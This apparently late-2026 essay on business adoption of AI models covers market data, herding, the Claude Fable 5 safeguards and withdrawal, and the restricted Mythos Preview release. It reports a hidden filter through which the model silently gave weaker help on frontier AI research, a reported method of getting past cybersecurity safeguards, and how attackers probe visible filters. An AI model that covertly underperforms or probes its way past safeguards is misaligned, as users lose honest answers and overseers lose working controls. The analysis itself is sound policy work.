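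Ramp also reports that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers switched from another AI vendor. In April, though, only about a third of Anthropic's customers were not paying OpenAI, so some of the 43 percent must have left a vendor other than OpenAI or kept paying OpenAI after "switching".

By October, Anthropic and OpenAI both had more customers than in April, so Anthropic's rise had not driven buyers away from OpenAI for long. In total, 56.8 percent of businesses paid for AI, so at least 29 percent, or about half of those buyers, must have paid both labs. SpaceXAI was third with 6.3 percent, up from 4.1 percent a month earlier.

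Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, but the figure covers only customers of one expense-management company. The index also misses free use and most bundled use. Google's share was only 4.5 percent in the spring, but many companies get its Gemini models as part of their subscription to Google's office software. A company that uses Claude through a cloud provider may appear only as a customer of that provider. Reports that prices are volatile and switching is easy also suit Ramp's business, because it helps companies control their AI spending, partly by routing requests to suitable models, as Sacra's *Model Routing Becomes AI Operating System* describes.

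### Copying or a better product?

Kharazian links Anthropic's growth to its coding tool, Claude Code. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending he could assign to a department in October. An engineer can judge a coding tool within days by whether the code works. Theory predicts that such informative private tests make cascades less likely.

He also gives some credit to Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, whose popularity drew attention to the company. In the study of Microsoft engineers described earlier, people were more likely to try a coding assistant if colleagues already used it. Similar copying could have brought Claude Code to many companies, but it still had to work well enough for them to keep paying.

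The price Anthropic could charge is evidence against a pure cascade. In April, it received 61 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway for 26 percent of the tokens, so its tokens cost about four and a half times the average for other providers. In the cascade model with tests that are right 60 percent of the time, a developer whose own test favours B still chooses A, but she puts the odds in favour of A at only 8 to 7. So small an edge would not justify paying several times the price. Buyers who did pay it must have had stronger evidence, or must have thought the crowd's choices contained much more information than they did. Part of the premium also reflects the fact that Anthropic's customers used it for difficult tasks and sent simple ones elsewhere.

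Anthropic's growth despite service problems is weak evidence in the other direction. In the weeks around April, its users had frequent outages, ran into usage limits and complained increasingly about the quality of results. Ramp's report said, "Claude has gotten worse." OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was cheaper and did the same tasks, and switching was easy. Yet the share of businesses that paid Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points in April, while OpenAI's fell by 2.9.

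Buyers who followed the crowd and ignored bad news could produce that result, but so could several more ordinary causes. A company that signs up in April may have decided in February. Labs impose usage limits when more people want a model than their computers can serve, so the limits partly reflect demand. The index records only whether a company pays, so a company that moved half its work from Anthropic to Codex during an outage would still count as a full Anthropic customer.

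Customers who use gateways can handle such failures automatically. On Vercel's gateway, about 3.5 percent of requests in the data to April 2026 succeeded only after the first attempt hit an error, a limit or a delay and the software sent them elsewhere. These customers don't need to judge which lab is more reliable or see what others are doing, and the software can send the next request back to the original choice. A sudden shift of traffic during an outage is therefore poor evidence of herding, even if thousands of companies switch within the same hour.

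### Which kinds of herding fit

Strong network benefits are the explanation that fits the records worst. OpenAI had the advantage of being first and led Anthropic by 20 points among Ramp's customers in December 2025, but four months later it was behind. If shared tools and habits had tied businesses to the most popular lab, OpenAI should have kept its lead for longer. Network benefits may still operate on a smaller scale, such as within a team that has built its work around one coding tool.

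Short cascades remain possible, since a new crowd could form after each launch and dissolve at the next. In the theory, buyers go back to their own tests when they suspect that the best option has changed, and new launches now give them reason to suspect this every few weeks. Easy switching doesn't rule out herding. A developer can try a model with one line of code, but finding out whether it is better for her work still takes time. If she skips that comparison and uses whatever others seem to be using, she is herding, even if she switches often.

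A shared public signal could also explain the same movements without any copying. Launches and their accompanying scores are public, so thousands of developers can react to them on the same day. Cases where the signal was wrong would help separate reactions to the signal from responses to quality. Llama 4 Maverick was one such case, and OpenRouter's ranking for that month showed no sign of a rush to use it.

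Reputational herding fits Ramp's figures better than the gateways'. Businesses with corporate cards mostly pay two famous labs, and often both, which protects a manager from blame for overlooking either. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models processed the majority of tokens. But the two datasets cover different purchases. Much of the spending in Ramp's data is probably on staff subscriptions, which the developers of open-weight models may hardly sell, and some companies avoid Chinese models for security reasons unrelated to a manager's reputation.

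Both gateways publish live rankings of the models their customers use. These rankings signal popularity, and the gateways could test their effect with little effort. Vercel, for example, could hide its ranking from a random half of new customers and compare their later choices with those of the other half. The customers who didn't see the ranking would be the control group that the Hugging Face data lacks.

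For a lab considering a delay, the typical customer may matter less than these records suggest. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. In a sample of 85,000, that is about 850 companies, mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm in this group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16 for the median firm overall. These firms can afford to test models properly, so they have less need to copy others. But they also resemble one another and often share investors. If they did switch labs together, the lab they left could lose most of its revenue from Ramp's customers while its adoption figure barely changed.

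## Claude Fable 5, its safeguards and its 18-day withdrawal, June 2026

Usage data seldom shows how buyers respond to a lab's caution, because caution rarely changes a product they already use. An exception came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, with safeguards that blocked some harmless work as well as dangerous work. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all customers for 18 days. Users had to decide first whether to put up with the safeguards, and then what to use while the model was unavailable.

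### An early launch with wide filters

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners, mainly for cyber defence. Mythos 5 was an upgrade to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. If the classifiers flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as part of an attempt to train a rival model on Fable's answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

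Anthropic knew that these filters would catch harmless requests. It wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and promised to narrow them later. In the earlier example of delay, a lab could either launch on time or spend longer on safety. Anthropic took a middle course by launching sooner with cruder filters, which left its customers to deal with the mistakes.

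By Anthropic's count, the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. If every session had carried a 5 percent risk, a person with 20 sessions a week would have had a 64 percent chance of triggering a filter at least once that week, but the actual risk depended heavily on the person's work. Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have met the filters constantly, while a web designer might never have met them. The filters also affected less obvious professions, such as law. A lawyer writing for the law firm Steptoe found that bland patent questions triggered them because the patents covered pharmaceutical products.

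As another safeguard, Anthropic required all Fable traffic, including that of businesses, to be stored for 30 days so that the company could detect attacks spread over many requests.

### The filter that users couldn't see

Anthropic had also restricted requests for help with developing leading AI models. Fable would still reply, but Anthropic would make its help less effective without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disclosed this practice in the model's system card, a long technical document, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

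Researchers complained loudly, and by the next day Anthropic had agreed to make the filter visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about biology already did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic faced a real trade-off between visible and hidden safeguards. An attacker can learn roughly where a visible filter's boundary lies by repeatedly rewording a request and seeing whether it is blocked. The lab therefore has to set the boundary well short of the dangerous requests, so that getting slightly past it yields nothing useful, but the filter then blocks more harmless requests. A hidden filter is much harder to probe, because a poor answer may only mean that the model is bad at the task, so the lab can target it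 narrowly and release it sooner. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's developer account made this argument: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust".

Honest users lose the same feedback. A researcher who gets bad advice about training a model may not notice, and if she does, she can't tell whether Fable is weak at the subject or Anthropic has held it back. A hidden filter also makes a developer's own test of the model less accurate if she does the restricted kind of work, which gives her more reason to rely on other people's choices.

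The complaints were about the restriction itself as well as its concealment. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it. Anthropic agreed only to make the restriction visible. It did so within about a day, too soon for lost sales to have been the reason, so public criticism was probably enough to prompt the change.

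### The order and the return

On Friday 12 June, the government imposed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and it got its last reply shortly before 7 p.m. Pacific time. The error message that followed recommended Opus 4.8.

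The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic tested the method and found that several weaker models could produce the same results without it, so it considered the flaw minor. It also argued that applying the same standard to every lab "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter filter, which it says stops the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The lawyer at Steptoe thought it "even touchier than before".

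### Second place or 94th

Filters also make it harder to measure how good a model is. Most evaluators reached Fable through its programming interface, where a flagged request produced a refusal. They could count the refusal as a failure or pass the question to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing firm Vals AI scored the model both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable got 93.18 percent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but got 55.56 percent and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38 percent of the questions.

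Both scores are correct, but they describe different products. The first applies if a developer's software sends refused requests to Opus 4.8, and the second applies if the developer hasn't set this up. A buyer who sees only a rank can't tell which score it is based on.

The fallback hardly changed Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14 percent with it and 74.92 percent without it, presumably because few of the questions touched the restricted subjects. A lab can therefore add fairly severe safeguards and keep its place on a general leaderboard. That removes one commercial reason to leave them out, but it also means that the overall score hides the safeguards' drawbacks from the minority of customers most affected by them.

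Separating Fable's own answers from the rest doesn't fully solve the problem. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable handled alone and 17.6 percent on tasks where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. The safeguards determined which tasks went into each group, so part of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

Scores can also go out of date when the lab adjusts a filter without changing the underlying model. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* repeats a report that Fable's score on one benchmark fell by about 10 points between June and its return. The figure is third-hand, but a fall would be unsurprising after a change that Anthropic said would catch more coding requests.

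### Did the filters put people off?

Demand was strong at launch despite the complaints. Vercel reported that within four days, customers on its gateway were sending Fable 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. When Fable came back with stricter filters, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the level before the withdrawal. It accounted for 13.2 percent of spending on the gateway in July, second only to Opus 4.8.

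Vercel found that nine in ten of the teams using Fable in July had not used it before, and concluded that the work had returned but the customers were different. That figure alone doesn't show that the first users left. If 100 teams had tried Fable in June, and all of them had returned in July alongside 900 new teams, nine in ten would be new even though nobody had left. Teams also had all of July to try the model, compared with less than four days in June.

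The volume is better evidence, because the newcomers would have pushed it well above its old level if all the original teams had returned and used Fable as heavily as before. So the original teams were probably using Fable less overall. They may have disliked the new filter, found another model during the withdrawal, or finished the experiments that people run in a model's first week.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports weaker demand. In its first month back, Fable accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models, compared with about 20 percent of Anthropic's July revenue on Vercel's gateway. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens in Ramp's data. Ramp thinks Fable's true share was even lower, because the businesses in this sample are somewhat more technical than its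 usual customers.

Ramp blames Fable's price rather than its filters. Its figures imply that businesses paid about twice as much per token for Fable as for Anthropic's other models, while Sol cost them slightly less per token than OpenAI's other models. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian adds that some companies were making cheaper models the default for all staff.

Price is a good explanation, but the data can't rule out the filters as a cause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in late July, and by August businesses were spending more on it than on Fable, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*. Opus 5 was cheaper, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that it also sent fewer cybersecurity requests to a weaker model than Fable did.

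A fairer test would compare companies in different industries. If filters kept buyers away, Fable should have done much worse among security and biotechnology firms than among, say, advertising agencies that paid the same price. Neither Ramp's nor Vercel's reports for these months break down Fable's customers by industry.

In a few cases, Anthropic clearly lost users because of the safeguards. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known abstract reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable because the 30-day storage rule would have exposed its secret questions. Weeks after Fable's return, Anthropic itself wrote that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

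Some of these losses were temporary. Anthropic later eased the biology filter, and *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) found in September that Fable's successor, Fable 5.1, would do security work. Anthropic had said at launch that it would narrow the filters, so the change doesn't show that it gave in to customers.

### Where users went during the withdrawal

Few businesses seem to have stopped paying Anthropic. The Ramp figures in this table come from the two reports already mentioned and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*:

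| | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying Anthropic (Ramp) | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.8% |
| Businesses paying OpenAI (Ramp) | 39.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% |
| Anthropic's share of gateway spending (Vercel) | 65% | 61% | 65% | |

Ramp's index would miss most of any shift, though, because it doesn't record when a company moves only part of its work to another lab.

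Vercel's figures are more sensitive, and Anthropic's share of spending fell in June while OpenAI's rose from 13.3 to 16.1 percent. But Fable wasn't on sale in May, so the end of its sales can't alone explain why Anthropic's share fell below its May level. Its share had also been 61 percent in April. Total spending on the gateway grew by 27 percent in June, so customers still spent about 19 percent more on Anthropic's models.

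The case for a large shift rests mainly on OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used the gateway's data to calculate each lab's weekly share of prompt tokens, the tokens that users send to a model. GLM-5.2 in this table is an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and MiniMax is another Chinese lab:

| Week | Anthropic | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June, before Fable | 19.1% | 0% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
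| 9–15 June, launch and withdrawal | 20.7% | 0% | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% | 4.5% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost, which is possible but doubtful given the timing and the other labs' figures. MiniMax, which the order didn't affect, lost 4.3 points in the last two weeks, compared with Anthropic's 3.1. Anthropic's share fell mostly because other models grew. Its traffic fell only about 5 percent from its peak, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens, and was still over a fifth higher than before Fable's launch.

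Users did not rush to GLM when Fable was withdrawn. The older GLM-5.1 had been processing about 63 billion prompt tokens a day, and in the three days after the withdrawal it processed 42, 36 and 50 billion. Traffic jumped to 231 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 345 billion the next day. By 19 June the new model had taken over from GLM-5.1. Fable's absence may have made developers more willing to try GLM-5.2, but the launch of a cheap new model prompted the move.

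The older model's brief surge in traffic is odd, and it resembles the surge in SpaceQwen downloads after Remyx AI announced a different model. Developers may have heard about GLM and tried whichever version they could find, or routing software may have sent their requests to the old model until the new one was ready. *Quantitative Analysis* does not establish which. Many of the new users were probably only experimenting, since Vercel found that the number of customers using GLM-5.2 grew much faster than the number of tokens the model processed.

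The withdrawal did cost Anthropic money. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the limits on Fable, and then recovered. In the earlier example of a delayed launch, the expensive outcome was a herd that stayed with a rival for half a year. The figures for July and August show no sign of such a herd.

### The rival that also had to wait

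Customers who wanted a better model than Opus 4.8 had few alternatives, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly objected to the government choosing who got access. Fable was already available again when Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way* reported in early July that OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 widely.

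This is close to the case in which both labs delay and most sales are postponed rather than lost. A lab that paused voluntarily could not count on its strongest rival being held back at the same time.

GPT-5.6's general release in July shows how quickly a rival's launch can attract users. Schmalbach, in *OpenAI Added 1M Users in a Day. Fable Is Still in Limbo*, reported OpenAI's statement that the combined number of active users of its coding tool, Codex, and ChatGPT Work rose from 6 to 7 million in just over 24 hours. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who described an "intense" 48 hours and announced looser usage limits. Fable had already been available again for more than a week, so the increase should not be attributed to its withdrawal. The figure also doesn't show how many of the added users had used Claude or stopped using it.

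Anthropic responded by changing how it charged for Fable. It had planned to drop the model from its subscriptions after 7 July and charge for it separately, because it was short of computing power. It extended the deadline to 12 July, then to 19 July, and finally made Fable a permanent part of its more expensive plans. Willison (2026) argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35 percent in the first part of the quarter, but the share of Ramp's business customers that paid Anthropic also kept growing, and many probably paid for both.

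### How a voluntary pause would differ

Anthropic's customers knew that the company hadn't chosen to withdraw Fable. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access, so customers had reason to wait, and they could blame the government. *Quantitative Analysis* followed discussions on Hacker News and Reddit and found that anger at the government peaked on the day of the order, while distrust of Anthropic grew over the next weeks and was stronger by 2 July. This is one analyst's reading of two forums, but it suggests that sympathy for a lab may not last long even when someone else is responsible. A lab that paused by choice might get no sympathy, or it might earn respect for its restraint.

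In other ways, the withdrawal was harsher than a planned delay. Customers lost access without notice to a model they were already using. A lab that postpones a launch takes nothing away and can keep selling its existing models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. The damage was limited because Fable had been on sale for only three days. Forrester, a research firm that *Quantitative Analysis* cites, judged that few companies had yet built it deeply into their systems. Anthropic's original plan would also have ended subscribers' free use of the model on 23 June, so part of any drop in use that month would have happened anyway.

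The withdrawal also gave companies a reason to keep a second lab's model ready, as *Quantitative Analysis* recommends. Some users already did, including a writer for Every who had been dividing work about evenly between Claude and Codex before the order (*Fable, Disabled*, 2026). Customers who use two labs' models can leave one lab on the day it pauses, but they can return just as easily.

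## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld from general release, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, two months before the government order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model until then, and voluntarily kept it off general sale. Some observers thought the lab was giving up sales to make the world's software safer. Others thought it was advertising, since calling a product too dangerous to sell attracts attention. Both could be partly true. Rivals have a reason not to withhold their own models if doing so means losing sales, but if it helps a lab sell its other products, they have a reason to do the same or to exaggerate how dangerous their models are.

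### Who got the model, and on what terms

Mythos Preview can do most kinds of work, but Anthropic restricted it mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Criminals who learn of such flaws before a company repairs them can use them to break in.

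Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, cost $5 for input and $30 for output.

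Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release did not follow from any commitment in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic loosened the restriction within weeks. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access if they met the company's security requirements. A week later, 63 days after the first announcement, Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters, went on general sale.

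On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Six days later it promised one within weeks and cited "swift progress", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Fable's broad filters may partly explain the change, because blocking most security work is easier than telling attackers from defenders.

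### How large the jump was

At first, most buyers and researchers could not test the claim themselves. Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, complained of "very bold claims that we can't assess" in a New York Times report that The Star reprinted as *Is Anthropic’s new AI really that scary?* (2026).

A few outside testers did have access. The British government's AI Security Institute ran the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

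Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the broadest review of the public evidence. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting one, which means working out how to use a known flaw to crash or take over a system. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend.

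Some early comparisons had made it look no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they used an older version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic's partners received. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version:

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the 32-step attack | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 |
| Finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
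| Months ahead of trend at exploitation (90% interval) | 7 (3 to 13) | 3 (1 to 5) |

The first row alone is weak evidence, because two equally good models would differ by at least three successes in ten about a quarter of the time. The second row and Epoch AI's index make a real lead more likely, although its size is uncertain.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching. A company that spends three times as much looking for flaws may find three times as many with the model it already had.

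Curl, a widely used code library, is a useful test because its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model may be as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are dangerous.

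The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them helps the case for withholding the model. Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, told the Times that hoarding such a tool leaves the real problem unsolved. But defenders mainly need to find flaws, and models already on sale could do much of that work. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Mythos Preview improved most clearly at exploiting flaws, which attackers need to do. Defenders need this ability less, though they also write exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, and Cloudflare used the model to spot minor flaws that become dangerous in combination.

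### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent.

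The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic's explanation is that many reports were recent, some developers patch without a public notice, and maintainers were overwhelmed. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Finding flaws faster may not make software safer unless people can also repair them faster. Developers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. Fable's filters therefore had to protect some software that maintainers hadn't yet repaired.

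The length of the head start also depended on what other labs released. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was about four months of normal progress behind Mythos Preview at exploiting vulnerabilities, and it had its own filters. Restricting Mythos Preview probably kept the strongest tool from attackers for longer than 16 days, but nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented.

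### What the restriction cost Anthropic

No public figure exists for the lost sales. In the earlier example, a lab that earned 10 a week from a new model would lose 90 by waiting nine weeks. That lab had nothing else to sell, whereas Anthropic still had its Opus models and released a new one, Opus 4.8, in late May. So Anthropic lost only the extra amount customers would have spent on Mythos Preview.

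Even that may overstate the loss, because Anthropic's customers were already hitting usage limits that spring. If the company had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, it might have had to ration its other models further. The shortage of computing power would also have been a commercial reason to restrict the model, though Anthropic did not cite it.

In the same month, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the share of Ramp's business customers paying for its products. Withholding Mythos Preview may still have cost Anthropic revenue. The businesses were paying for products that Anthropic had not withheld, and Ramp's index would not capture the lost spending of a company that kept a small Claude subscription but would have spent heavily on Mythos Preview. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown if it had sold the model.

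### Did withholding the model advertise it?

On a podcast in April, OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him calling the restriction "clearly incredible marketing" and comparing Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then sells bomb shelters for $100 million. Altman runs a competing lab, and $100 million was the amount of free use Anthropic had offered, not a price it charged. But Schneier, who doesn't run a rival lab, also called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move".

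The announcement created demand for access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios argued that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous skills while keeping those skills from criminals. Being on the access list could also become a signal, because a security firm that sees competitors using Mythos Preview may want it without knowing how much better it is.

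Withholding a model is poor proof of its quality. A lab with a mediocre model loses less by keeping it off the market than a lab with an excellent one, so it could easily withhold the model and claim that it is excellent. The outside tests and the flaws that partners had to repair made Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview more credible.

Partners' praise deserves some caution, since Anthropic decided who kept access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that testers might fear losing early access if they shared unflattering results, and suggested that a neutral board choose the testers instead. In May 2026, only a handful of the organisations that had used Mythos Preview would discuss it with the Times.

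Any effect of the publicity on sales of Anthropic's other models is hard to see. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points in April, less than the average of about 5.5 points a month over the previous two months. Ramp's customers also didn't rush to buy Fable 5 when it came back on sale, although its price and filters may have put them off.

These figures count against the idea that a frightening claim is enough to start herding among buyers. A buyer who believed the claim learned about the capability of a model she couldn't buy, but nothing about the safety of the Claude models on sale. The figures don't rule out a benefit from the publicity, since growth in April might have been even slower without it, and investors and governments may have paid more attention than customers did.

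Anthropic's motives are a separate question. A lab can restrict a model because it is worried about the risks and also welcome the publicity. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such risks, told the Times that the company didn't know the best way to release a model like this.

### What rivals did next

OpenAI also restricted some models, but it gave up much less than Anthropic. Its programme for vetted security workers, Trusted Access for Cyber, had begun in February. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small group of companies in that programme. OpenAI's restriction was therefore not simply a copy of Anthropic's.

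A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) offered vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but to give only the top tiers the least restricted model. It argued against having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", an apparent criticism of Anthropic's short list of partners.

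The main difference was that ordinary customers could buy OpenAI's best model but not Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for every purpose, including writing code or analysing documents, while OpenAI withheld only the version of its model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) warned that the new filters on security requests might annoy some users at first, but they could still use the model for most other purposes.

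About a week after Altman's criticism became public, he announced, in a post that Neowin reproduced, that OpenAI would give GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders". The general version was already on sale, so this was less of a reversal than it seems. Even vetted users could not use the model to write malware or steal passwords, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

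After Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic and OpenAI had similar arrangements. Two weeks later, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of whether models can reproduce known flaws, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The small difference means little, since Epoch AI thinks the leading models have nearly reached the highest score the test allows.

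Other labs responded mainly by accepting more government testing. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government early access to new models, as Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported. The agreement fulfilled a pledge the government had made in July 2025, so Mythos Preview was not its only cause. It did not commit the labs to withholding anything from customers.

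### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019 with its text generator, GPT-2. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news or impersonate others, so it released the smallest version in February and three larger ones over the next nine months. OpenAI meant the delay to give researchers time to study the model's biases and prepare for misuse.

OpenAI gave up little revenue, since it was releasing the model for anyone to download, but it did give up being first to release a language model of that size. It kept to its schedule to provide a complete example of a staged release, even though larger models from others were already available when it released the full version in November. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), had found "minimal evidence of misuse", which could mean that the caution worked or that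 the danger was small.

The GPT-2 case also showed that withholding a model can attract attention. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) recalled that the decision to withhold GPT-2 made headlines and that AI researchers talked about the model all year.

OpenAI hoped that staged release would become a normal part of responsible publishing. Some developers adopted it, but it was hard to carry out. In 2022, Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers and planned to publish the parameters later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

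Anthropic's decision to withhold a model in 2022 attracted much less attention. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up the race between labs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November, and Anthropic did not release Claude widely until March 2023. Anthropic gave up the chance to introduce the public to this kind of chatbot, and it got almost no publicity for doing so because few outsiders knew what it was holding back.

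Rivals did not follow Anthropic's restraint, and ChatGPT's success pushed other companies to release their own chatbots, so Anthropic may have delayed the race by a few months at most. OpenAI stayed ahead among Ramp's business customers until April 2026, but its later products and marketing also contributed to that lead, and Claude might not have been as popular as ChatGPT even if Anthropic had released it earlier.

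## The training and release pauses of autumn 2026

Few outsiders knew in 2022 that Anthropic was holding back the first Claude. In the second half of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced what they were stopping, and both said that caution was hurting them. The labs stopped several different activities, all of which news reports called pauses, and customers could have noticed only a few of them.

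### Who stopped what

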